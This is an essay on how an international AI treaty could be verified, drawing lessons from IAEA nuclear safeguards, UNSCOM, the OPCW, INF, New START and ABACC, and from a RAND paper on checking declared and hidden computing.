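Inspection intervals only loosely match the time a state would need to turn the most dangerous material into bomb components. A state that diverted finished metal the day after an inspection could have those components weeks before the next one.

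Material accounting has a more basic weakness, which a worked example brings out. The agency calculates

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose that a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finishes with 320 kg. The books say that 350 kg should be left, so 30 kg is missing, nearly four significant quantities.

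The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant checks its records against measurements. For 8,000 kg, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. A gap of 30 kg is therefore ordinary and doesn't show that anyone stole plutonium.

The agency usually accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, it can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 132 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would then set off the alarm 6% of the time, barely more often than an honest operator would. The chance of detection would reach 90% only if the thief took about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the agency's figures.

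Measuring more often helps a little. With monthly balances, the plant would handle 667 kg between checks, and if the uncertainty stayed at 1% of the material handled, it would fall to about 6.7 kg. A single theft of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about a third of the time. But an honest plant would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still be very hard to spot. At large plants, the agency therefore depends heavily on seals, cameras and detectors as well as the accounts.

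### Iraq: a secret programme beside the inspected one

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors who regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and they uncovered a large weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets at undeclared sites, and had done some of its secret work at Tuwaitha itself. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop inspectors from following a convoy of lorries carrying the equipment away.

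Iraq's declared reactor fuel was still there, so the accounting had not failed, but the agency's checks had been too narrow. A paper the IAEA prepared for its General Conference two years earlier said that inspections aimed mainly to confirm, on time, that a facility's records were correct. The comprehensive agreement also covered undeclared material, but in practice inspectors had few ways to look for it.

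The agency responded in 1993 with a programme of reforms. Some, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already visit, needed no new legal authority. The rest went into the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. The protocol also gives inspectors access to many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, but on as little as two hours' when they are already at a nuclear site.

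States choose whether to sign the Additional Protocol. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force, according to IAEA figures. In the other 47, the agency can still check declared material but is much less likely to find an undeclared programme.

### North Korea: detection without a remedy

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and laboratories found that the samples were inconsistent with the declaration.

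Part of the evidence came from radioactive decay. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so a laboratory can work out the date of separation from the proportion that has built up since. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9% after two and 13% after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, not one, so it could have had much more than 90 grams.

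In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, which American satellite photographs had helped to identify. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. The agency had exposed a false declaration within a year, a far better result than in Iraq. But it never obtained a full account of the plutonium, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to the country among the agency's priorities.

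### Iran: what happens when access ends

The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) records that Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974. In 2002 an Iranian exile group, rather than inspectors, publicly revealed the unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then pieced together much of Iran's earlier secret work, and in later years they found nuclear material at places Iran had not declared, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board notes. Environmental sampling made this possible because uranium particles can remain on a surface long after the equipment is gone.

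On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked first, and the United States later joined in. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

All inspection in Iran stopped. In September, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its Board that he and Iran's foreign minister had just agreed in Cairo on how to resume it (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but not to the bombed ones. A new law required Iranian authorities to consult the Supreme National Security Council before deciding on each request, a foreign ministry spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi*.

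A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. In September, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, and the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency proposed a gradual return and said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met.

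The main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, the agency's estimate of Iran's stock on 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but when Gharibabadi spoke it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months. The lack of checks does not prove that Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme. Iran says it is meeting its obligations, and Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

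Iran also distrusts what the agency does with its information. Gharibabadi suggested that the request to inspect was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). In 2025 Iranian officials accused the agency of leaking confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. The public evidence for that charge is thin. The model agreement forbids the agency to pass on what it learns, apart from necessary reports to the Board and its own staff. But an accurate list of a country's nuclear sites would be useful to anyone planning to bomb them. A list of its largest data centres, with the number of chips in each, would be useful in the same way, so a government that expected an attack would have a reason to leave some data centres out.

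### Chips, weights and algorithms

The table compares nuclear material with the three things a country needs to build and use an AI model.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, with measurement error | Yes, one by one | Copies are easy to make and hide | No |
| Who can produce it? | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few companies | Anyone with enough chips, data and skill | Researchers anywhere |
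| Can a thief copy it and leave the original? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What traces does it leave? | Particles that can last for years | Heat and power use while running | Few that its owner cannot delete | Publications, if any |
| Does the dangerous amount change? | Very little | It falls as algorithms improve | One copy is enough | One explanation may be enough |

Chips suit this kind of accounting better than plutonium does. They are separate items with serial numbers, so the books should balance exactly. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, scraps 3,000 and then has 116,400, inspectors know that 600 are missing, and the operator cannot attribute the gap to measurement error. A cheating operator would have to falsify the records. It might claim to have scrapped chips that it had moved elsewhere, or leave dummies in the racks. The IAEA's list of known concealment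 methods includes close equivalents of both. Inspectors could respond by watching operators destroy broken chips and testing a random sample of the remaining chips.

The small number of chipmakers also helps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves and their supply chain, because a search for secret data centres might well miss some. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory, then follow them to a declared data centre and install cameras there. Chips that companies sold before the system began would be harder to track. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to judge whether a country's first declaration was complete, as they did in North Korea, but without radioactive decay to help them.

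Counting chips also does not show what people use them for. Nuclear safeguards face a milder version of this problem. An operator can make undeclared plutonium by putting extra uranium into a declared reactor, but inspectors can detect this partly by measuring the reactor's power. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without moving any chips, and its power use may not reveal the change.

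Accounting doesn't work for model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place and the records still match. Inspectors also have less time to respond to a theft than to a forbidden training run. If monthly inspectors recognise a 100-day run at their first visit, they have at least 70 days before it finishes, whereas a thief with chips ready could be running stolen weights within hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This approach relies more on guarding the weights than on accounting for them. Once a copy has escaped, inspectors can't establish how many others exist.

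Better algorithms cause a slower problem, which may be the most serious one for a treaty. Any agreement that limits training needs a threshold, such as the 10^27 FLOP in MacAskill's plan. Suppose that researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. A model that needs C FLOP today will need

C × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. Three years later, a model that once needed 10^27 FLOP would need only about 4.4 × 10^25. A run of 100 days would take roughly 5,100 H100 chips at their theoretical peak, instead of 116,000. Inspectors who kept the old threshold would miss it, and inspectors who lowered the threshold to keep up would have to watch far more buildings.

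*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that several data centres of about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. A cheat could then stay under any limit on single sites. Nuclear enrichment has also become easier to hide, since a modern centrifuge plant is much less conspicuous than the huge plants of the 1940s. But even a well-designed bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, and AI has no known physical minimum of that kind at the levels that matter here.

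An AI treaty should also not copy one of the exemptions in nuclear safeguards. The model agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban, such as submarine reactors. The state must tell the agency the total quantity, but need not reveal any classified work. Few countries have wanted to use this exemption for uranium. But armed forces are already important users of AI, and a similar clause would let a government declare a data centre military and shut inspectors out.

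### The states that safeguards were not designed to check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have instead made "voluntary offer" agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each state gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. Each state can also withdraw material from safeguards as its agreement allows.

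These agreements began as a political concession. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* traces the American one to 1967, when Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a treaty that would impose inspections on them alone. The United States signed the agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980. It reassured allies that their nuclear industries would not bear a burden that American companies escaped. Nobody expected it to show whether the United States was making bombs, which the treaty allows.

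The results are therefore modest. For 2024, the agency concluded that material at the selected facilities in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion would still be true if a government had withdrawn material to put in a warhead, as long as its agreement allowed this.

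The United States and China are the countries an AI inspectorate would most need to check, and neither has ever accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards on its own territory. Under an AI version of their current agreements, each would choose which of its data centres to list as open to inspection and could later withdraw chips from monitoring. In practice, both also sit on the IAEA's Board of Governors every year, so under the same model each would help judge any complaint against itself.

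## Whether a neutral agency or the rivals themselves should inspect

An international agency could inspect data centres in the United States and China with its own staff, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, or each country could send inspectors to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles. An agency's findings can persuade governments that have no inspectors of their own, provided they believe its staff are independent. Under mutual inspection, each side trusts its own people, so the inspectors need not be impartial, but the arrangement ends when either government stops admitting the other's inspectors.

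### How American spies used the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The commission had no satellites or spies. Governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying their salaries (United Nations, 2000). The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph.

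Iraq became good at moving evidence before inspectors arrived. In February 1996 UNSCOM began using scanners supplied by the United States to listen to the radios of the Iraqi units that hid the evidence and also guarded Saddam Hussein, according to a press report in the archive of the Global Policy Forum. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. American officials confirmed the eavesdropping, but said that UNSCOM had asked for it and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to hide evidence and guard Saddam.

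UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, but they apparently did not know about another, which Gellman (1999) revealed in the Washington Post. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. For three years its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. American technicians, at least two of whom worked for the CIA, built the relays and hid antennas in them that could intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. The intercepts concerned ordinary military business, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in Iraqi troop rotations.

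Officials told Gellman that they wanted a source of their own because a multinational body might not last. The CIA informed UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, but not the Swedish and Australian chairmen he served under. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions and reported them to Tehran. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the Americans for an explanation, which they did not give.

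Gellman relied on anonymous sources and documents. Rolf Ekeus, the former Swedish chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. The evidence for the hidden antennas is therefore weaker than the evidence for the scanners. But the scanners alone would have given Iraq a fair reason to object, since information from a disarmament inspection had reportedly helped another government bomb the country.

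Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before either story appeared, so the revelations did not cause it to shut the inspectors out. But they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, because Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying and now had evidence.

### What its successor changed

A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Most of its staff would have UN contracts and could not take instructions from any government. It could accept experts lent free of charge by governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Iraqi oil sales paid for the commission, according to the United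 Nations' *UNMOVIC*, so it did not depend on governments' contributions.

UNMOVIC would still accept intelligence from governments, but could not give any out. The intelligence would go only to its chairman and one office, which would assess how useful it was. Hans Blix, the first chairman, had run the IAEA and wanted several sources for every claim, because governments also supplied disinformation. He told International Information Programs, a US government news service, that governments will not give an agency their best material unless it keeps intelligence secure.

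These rules made it harder to keep experienced inspectors. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. De Messieres wrote for the Washington Institute that some Security Council members who wanted to placate Iraq were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms control specialists. A government that expects to fail an inspection can therefore use neutrality as an argument for less experienced inspectors.

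UNMOVIC, the reformed UN inspection commission, worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no sign of the large weapons programmes that American officials had described. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The commission had done a good job, but the United States preferred its own intelligence. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if it reported that China was keeping the rules and American agencies disagreed.

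### Disputes at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has checked compliance with the chemical weapons ban since 1997. Its inspectors are international employees, so from the start it had much of the independence that the UN had to give UNMOVIC. Member states have still fought over who runs it, what it may investigate and whether to believe its findings.

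In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, had led the campaign against him and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there as the case for war was growing. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, later directors had seen that they could be removed if they lost the support of the largest contributor.

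Russia has criticised the OPCW mainly over Syria. In 2018 members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. Before then, it could say only whether an attack had happened. Russia said the change politicised a technical body. The following year the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. Two former inspectors disagreed, and leaked documents revealed the dispute. The OPCW replied that the two had not seen all the evidence, and in 2023 a separate team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine. Russia still cites the leaks as proof of bias. The later investigation supports the original finding, but an agency that keeps its internal disagreements secret looks worse when they come out.

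### How an AI agency could lose its neutrality

An AI agency would find it hard to recruit independent inspectors, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for American or Chinese companies. An engineer on loan from one of these companies would expect to go back and might avoid offending it. Permanent staff would be more independent, but their knowledge would soon be out of date. The agency could hire engineers for five years and bar them from returning to the industry for two years afterwards, though it would have to pay them very well.

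The largest contributors to an agency's budget gain influence over it, as the Bustani affair suggests. The agency could instead be funded by a levy on chips, much as UNMOVIC was funded by Iraqi oil revenue. If chipmakers sold $300 billion worth a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million. The chipmakers' home government could still stop the payments, so the agency would also need reserves.

Borrowed equipment would worry China most, because American companies might well supply the monitoring devices as well as the chips. After Iraq, Chinese officials would have good reason to take every device apart before it entered a data centre.

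Intelligence is harder to make neutral, because a government that supplies tips also decides which ones to withhold. If the United States gave the agency 40 suspected Chinese sites and nobody gave it any American ones, even honest inspectors who followed up every lead would search only China. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would not help, because it only keeps secrets from leaking out. The agency would need several suppliers of intelligence, commercial satellite images, and a quota of searches that it chose at random.

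### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

Rivals that distrust an agency's equipment can bring their own. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it was still not in force in 1988 because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to measure an explosion.

The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which needs an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure the shaking of the ground from a distance, which did not require foreigners to work beside their bombs.

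Seismic measurements depend heavily on the local rock. A simple version of the relationship is

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the site. Suppose that a is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site because its rock carries the waves better. An American who used the Nevada value would overestimate every Soviet explosion by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250. Measuring one explosion of known size at each site would remove most of this error.

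In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each would let the other measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at its test site (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*). The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with scientists from both countries present (White House announcement, Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviets invited the Americans to drill a hole there with their own rig, which meant letting American military transports fly the rig across the Soviet Union. The Nevada test cost $25 million (Los Angeles Times, *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

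On the day of the second test, the White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library (1988)). That was too soon for a careful scientific judgement, and the United States had favoured CORRTEX from the start. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, offers better evidence. It recounts that the two sides used the comparison to agree on verification rules, and that the treaty took effect in 1990. Participants also say the work built trust between the two countries' weapons scientists and led to later cooperation.

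### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other eliminate its missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which closely resembled a banned one. Inspectors could not tell what the factory was producing by visiting missile bases.

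The treaty therefore let each side watch one of the other's plants permanently. On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk and a Soviet team arrived at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter at all hours for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plant, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. A data centre would be harder to check, because somebody can send a forbidden model out over a cable or carry it out in a pocket. Gate inspectors could still see whether chips were coming in or going out.

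Each government had its own people living in the other's country, so both had a reason to treat their visitors well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* lists equal treatment of the two teams among the main topics of the early meetings. The host built the inspectors' permanent housing and the visitors paid for it. After each inspection, the two sides produced two originals of the report and each kept one, so neither could later change the record. A joint commission in Geneva handled arguments about the gates, which were a major topic for its first 18 months.

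The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty stayed in force. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. By then neither country had inspectors who could help settle the dispute.

### New START

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. Each could also make up to 18 visits a year to check the data. On ten of these visits, inspectors could go to a base with deployed weapons, choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could keep covered.

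A small quota of inspections can reveal widespread cheating but may miss occasional cheating. If a country had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors chose one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding a violation within the year. If it had overloaded only 2%, the chance would be 18%, and reaching 64% would take five years. That was acceptable for warheads because a few extra would hardly change the nuclear balance, but a single hidden data centre might be enough to change the balance in AI.

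The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine (The Republic). The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. Some people called what remained a "zombie" treaty (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*), though both governments continued to observe its limits (Breaking Defense, 2026).

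New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Trump wants a new treaty, and his officials want it to address China's growing arsenal, but China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage". The United States and China therefore cannot simply extend an existing inspection arrangement to AI.

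### Why reciprocity fails when relations do

A government stays in a mutual inspection agreement while what it learns is worth more to it than what it gives away. Suppose the United States values its visits to China at 12 and the harm from admitting Chinese inspectors at 7, while China values its visits at 8 and the harm at 5. Both gain, and each knows that it will lose its own access if it obstructs the other's inspectors. Now suppose a crisis over Taiwan raises the harm to each by 4, because each fears that the other's inspectors are choosing targets. The United States still gains slightly, since 12 exceeds 11. China would lose, since 8 is less than 9, so it withdraws, and the United States loses its access too. The agreement lasts only as long as the less willing side wants it, so it can fail in a crisis, when both sides most need to know what the other is doing.

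A government that is cheating also has less to fear from losing access. If it expects its secret project to succeed within six months, it will not care much about next year's visits. It can blame its withdrawal on an unrelated quarrel, and the other side will struggle to tell whether it is cheating or just angry.

When New START inspections stopped, each side could still count the other's missile silos from space. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model, so stopping AI inspections would leave a bigger gap in verification.

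Mutual inspection also becomes unwieldy as membership grows. If all n members inspect one another, there are n(n − 1) inspection arrangements, or 2 for two members and 72 for nine. Most small members could not afford to take part. If only the United States and China inspected, the other members would have to rely on what those two told them, and the two might agree to overlook each other's violations.

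### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil combine inspection by a neutral agency with inspection by each other. Both had ambitious nuclear programmes under military governments in the 1970s and early 1980s, and foreign governments worried that either might build a bomb. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and after civilian rule returned, their presidents promised in 1985 to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

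Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and six of the twelve members of its secretariat. The two most senior officials, one from each country, alternate in the top post every year. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's facilities. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that these inspectors work most of the time in their own country's nuclear industry and that ABACC calls them up for particular missions. They therefore understand the plants they visit. The two countries split the annual budget of about $5 million equally, according to Dunlap's *ABACC to the future* (2022). ABACC has no laboratories, so each country's laboratories may analyse the other's samples.

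The IAEA also checks both countries, under an agreement that took effect in 1994. The agreement requires it to make "independent measurements and observations" rather than simply accept ABACC's findings. The two agencies usually inspect together and share equipment, but each reaches its own conclusion. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024.

ABACC does not divide its inspections equally between the two countries. In 2024 it spent 387 inspector-days on Brazil's 25 facilities and 156 on Argentina's 50. Brazil received more partly because inspectors had to be at one of its power stations almost constantly while the station moved spent fuel. An AI agreement would need similar flexibility. If one country had 400 large data centres and the other had 150, a quota of 30 visits per country would cover 7.5% of the first country's sites and 20% of the second's.

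*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) explains that if inspectors find a discrepancy they cannot resolve, the secretariat reports it to the commission, which informs the country concerned. The paper describes no serious breach in ABACC's first 30 years, so nobody knows how well this procedure would work in one. With two members from each country, the commission could split evenly over a serious accusation. The IAEA could still take the case to its own Board.

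### A mixed system for two AI powers

An AI version could begin with a joint US-Chinese inspectorate in which each country appointed half the leadership. Each country's inspectors would visit the other's data centres. A third party would join every visit, take its own measurements and report to all project members. This third party could be an international agency or a group of states that neither power controls, such as Brazil, Switzerland and Singapore.

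The members would have to decide whose suspicion counted. Suppose that the rival's inspectors would notice a violation 60% of the time and the third party 50%, and that they would wrongly suspect an honest site 20% and 5% of the time. If their judgements were independent, the two ways of combining them would give these results:

| Rule | Violations caught | Honest sites accused |
|---|---|---|
| Either can raise the alarm | 80% | 24% |
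| Both must agree | 30% | 1% |

Letting either rival start a closer inspection would make sense, since a mistaken suspicion would only waste time. A formal accusation should need the third party's agreement, because a rival has a motive to exaggerate. The third party would also protect the smaller members against a private deal between the two powers.

Having neutral inspectors as well as the rivals' own would help most in a crisis. The treaty could say that the neutral inspectors' visits would continue if either power stopped admitting the other's inspectors. Under New START, one government's decision ended all on-site checks. With this arrangement, a government that wanted to end them would have to expel the neutral inspectors too, and would find it harder to claim that it was only keeping out enemy spies. It could still expel them, as North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December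 2002, but other governments would have a clearer warning.

ABACC's success does not show that mutual inspection would work for the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil were rivals but not enemies, and neither had a bomb to give up. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of ABACC's directors, told Dunlap that trust had started among engineers and spread upwards to politicians, and she doubted that the model would take hold elsewhere. Her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto was more hopeful and thought that parts of it could work even in the Middle East. North and South Korea agreed to inspect each other in the early 1990s but never did. A contributor to an Institute for Science and International Security publication argues that the Koreas should have built some confidence in each other before negotiating inspections.

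Some of ABACC's features would work badly for AI. Its part-time inspectors can go back to their power stations without doing much harm, but an engineer from a Chinese AI company who had spent a week in an American competitor's data centre might take home valuable ideas. An AI inspectorate would probably need full-time staff, even if that meant less expertise. Countries can also use a mixed system as an excuse to refuse stronger checks. For decades Argentina and Brazil declined to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activity, and pointed to ABACC as evidence of their openness.

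The mixed system still looks better than either alternative for a project that includes both powers. The United States would probably not rely on an agency alone for something it considered vital, and the other members could not rely solely on inspections by Washington and Beijing. Neither power would accept the whole arrangement now, but they could start with something like the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would carry out a training run of an agreed size, and both teams would measure it with their own instruments while the third party took separate readings. If the measurements disagreed, the engineers could look for the reason before anyone alleged cheating. Hastings-Woodhouse already recommends that an American AGI project develop verification technology and work with other countries on common standards. A joint test would cost little compared with a frontier model, and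 it could use a small, ordinary model that neither side minded revealing.

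## Checking declared computing and finding undeclared computing

A data centre can switch to training a forbidden model without moving any chips, so inspectors need to both check how owners use their declared computing and search for undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might do both. The RAND working paper draws on 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as hardware security and AI policy, but it had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published.

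### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues break compliance down into four claims, which inspectors can check separately:

1. The owner really did the computing it declared. If it says that it trained a certain model on certain data, it did.
2. The declared computing follows the rules. For example, the model passed the safety tests that the agreement requires.
3. The declared data centres did no other large piece of work.
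4. The owner has no large hidden data centres, and no scattered chips that work together as one.

If all four are true, the owner cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, meaning with thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Many of the methods rely on samples and estimates, so a much smaller violation could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

A government that wants to cheat will normally choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, it would build a hidden data centre. Catching 99% of false declarations instead of 95% would then do almost nothing to prevent cheating.

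### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues find six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Three are technical and three depend on people. In its full form, each layer could help check all four claims.

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most direct view of how the chips are used. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record which code, data and weights the chip used, sign the record with a secret key, and keep a count so that the owner could not delete anything unnoticed. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with versions of these features, but the features would probably not withstand an attack by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Companies often cannot repair such flaws after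 manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps copy the data that passes between chips or servers so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could add taps to existing data centres. But a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples or short fingerprints of the data. Tapping the faster links between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign cutting-edge equipment. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

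Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. If a company says that half its chips were idle but the building drew full power, inspectors know something is wrong. Sensors are simple and do not read the owner's data, but they are imprecise, because a busy chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed. An accurate system might need a sensor on every chip, or millions in total.

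Whistleblower programmes would be much quicker to set up. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors guard, so that the employer cannot tell who has reported something. Inspectors could ask each visitor whether the employer's declarations match what they have seen. Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

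A large project has many people who might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 95% with 300 staff, but only 26% with 30. A government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal group, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

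Interviews might catch people who would never volunteer information, because accomplices may contradict each other. How useful interviews are depends on how well the accomplices lie. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies already intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. But other members of an agreement cannot easily check what an agency tells them.

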